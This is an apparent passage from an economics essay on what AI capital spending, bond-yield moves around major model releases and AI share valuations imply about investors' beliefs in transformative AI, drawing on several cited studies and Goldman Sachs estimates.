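*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) builds a model from the capital spending of five large technology companies, which it projects will rise from $155 billion in 2022 to about $1.09 trillion in 2027. For this spending to be worthwhile, productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold. Allowing for further jumps of the same size, the model gives expected long-run growth of about 7% a year. Uncertainty about the future increases demand for safe bonds, so the safe interest rate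 rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three points.

The first step is the weakest. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* objects that the beliefs needed to justify the spending may be false. Companies may be building too much, or spending heavily to keep rivals out.

### How bonds moved when companies released AI models

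A more direct approach is to look at how interest rates move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. Its July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because the price of a safe bond depends only on how investors value future money, while a share price also depends on the company's profits.

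Yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this was chance by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the many kinds of bond they tested, they found that changes as large as the real ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30 trading days either side.

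The results are stronger for releases that seemed like good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected general AI sooner or later than before. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast date closer, but did not change reliably around the other 13.

The finding holds when any one release is dropped, but it can lose statistical significance when two or three are left out. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily, leaving few ordinary days that year for comparison.

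It is also the opposite of what the simple growth story predicts. Taken literally, the standard model says each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that would be about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe of investors who were bidding up AI shares at the time. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi call these estimates surprisingly large and discuss three other explanations:

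- AI may make shareholders richer but threaten the incomes of people who hold safe bonds, who then save more.
- AI gains may go mostly to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra income.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer.

The economist Caleb Maresca models the first explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return investors demand on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. At those rates, the required return on shares would exceed growth by about nine percentage points instead of the four assumed above, and the $1,500 trillion would shrink to about $670 trillion. However, theory doesn't settle whether interest rates should rise or fall. In Maresca's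 earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

Kung and colleagues favour the third explanation, safer government debt. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points, so a small rise in expected growth would be enough to explain the fall in yields around the releases. But Andrews and Farboodi find little change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

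Who stands to gain from a model may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates releases of closed models from releases of open-weight ones. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around the closed releases but rose around the open-weight ones. That would fit the first explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other differences between the companies could also produce this result.

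### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Investors might also pay a high price for AI shares because those shares would do well just when the investors lost their jobs to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), written mostly by AI agents to Chen's specification, models this idea. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50%, but a typical household's share of that total halves, so its consumption falls by a quarter. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while dividends on other shares rise by 20%.

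With the risk aversion Chen assumes, a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before (0.75⁻⁴). Households will therefore pay extra for shares that pay out in that situation, for the same reason they buy fire insurance.

| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of dividends | Price of other shares, as a multiple of dividends |
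|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

These figures assume no risk of extinction. If one in five such leaps killed everyone, the multiple would fall from 26.5 to 20.5, because nobody would be alive to collect the insurance.

Chen's model shows that a high price needn't mean that investors think full automation is likely, or that they expect AI shares to earn a good return. They may buy the shares as insurance against automation, just as people buy fire insurance knowing they will probably lose money on it. It is unclear how much of today's prices this explains. If investors were buying Nvidia's shares as insurance, they should have wanted more of them when AI seemed to be arriving sooner, but the share price did not move unusually around the AI model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. This is weak evidence because Nvidia's share price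 moves so much for other reasons.

Households would have less need of this insurance if they expected the government to tax the gains from AI and share them out, so the price of AI shares would fall even if the companies' profits did not. Chen finds that such transfers could work even if they were very wasteful. In an extreme case where output rises tenfold but household consumption halves, a 30% tax on AI owners would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even with more than a quarter of the money lost in the transfer.

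### Goldman Sachs's two comparisons

In October 2025, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI's productivity gains in the United States would generate capital income with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. According to Fortune (2025), they concluded that the AI spending boom was "not too big", because the gains far exceeded the investment.

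A month later, two of the bank's analysts compared the same $8 trillion with share prices and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. AI-related companies had gained more than $19 trillion in market value, at or beyond the top of the range. Fortune (2025) quotes the analysts as saying that the market was running "well ahead of the macro impact". Both conclusions can be true, because a company can make a good investment in a data centre even if its shares are too expensive.

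The rise in share prices may be easier to justify than this comparison suggests, because many of the companies sell worldwide while the $8 trillion covers only US gains, and some of the rise had nothing to do with AI. But the $8 trillion belongs to all owners of capital, including the firms that use AI, so AI companies can expect only part of it. Quartz's *Goldman Sachs says the AI gold rush has barely begun* reports that the bank expected AI to add $20 trillion to the US economy in all, so the $8 trillion would leave 60% for others.

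The $1,500 trillion of labour income is almost 190 times Goldman's $8 trillion. Goldman counted the profit from a limited rise in US productivity, while the larger number is the total pay of the world's workers. An investor can use Goldman's number to argue that AI shares are overpriced, or the larger one to argue that they are cheap, without making an arithmetical mistake.

### Why the same price fits many beliefs

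AI companies could justify their valuations without automating all work. Damodaran's August calculation requires $5 trillion of revenue in 2036, which AI could earn by doing a fifth of the world's paid work at a quarter of the old wage. Earning that much doesn't require AGI, although Cahn says in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) that technology companies now have to deliver it. He could be right if prices for ordinary AI work collapse.

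In PIMCO's example, 4.9 billion people each generate $20 a month in revenue, which would give AI sellers about $1.2 trillion a year. Paying for this entirely out of US labour savings would cut labour's share of US national income by four percentage points, a very large shift. But most of those people would live outside the US, so the cost would be spread over a much larger wage bill.

Even if investors did value AI companies only for their profits from full automation, the price would not reveal how likely they thought it was. The price depends on several unknowns multiplied together:

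value = present value of labour income × chance of automation × reduction for delay × sellers' profit as a share of wages

Each row of the next table gives a value of about $5 trillion, using the same growth and cost of capital as before.

| Chance of full automation | Years until it happens | Sellers' profit as a share of the old wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | 6% |
| 20% | 20 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 30 | 2.1% |
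| 50% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 5 | 0.4% |

Someone who is certain that AI will replace all workers within five years can agree on the share price with someone who gives it an 8% chance of doing so within ten, because they also disagree about profits. The insurance motive adds another unknown. If investors value money about three times as highly in a world without jobs, as in Chen's example, the 8% in the first row would mean they actually put the chance below 3%.

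Comparing share prices with interest rates can help narrow down what investors expect from AI. In 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argued that if investors expected AGI, interest rates and the prices of AI assets would both be high. AI shares have since risen sharply, while real interest rates have stayed within their historical range. Investors may expect large profits without explosive growth, or give explosive growth only a small chance. Or they may expect growth that leaves many people poorer, which would hold interest rates down.

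Share-price reactions to AI news are ambiguous in the same way. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the next trading day. Fortune (2026) suggests that investors either didn't believe him or had already factored AGI into the share price. Shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15% the same day, which an analyst attributed to OpenAI's newest model having become the best available. On this reading, investors had revised their expectations about which company would get the money, not about whether AI would replace labour.
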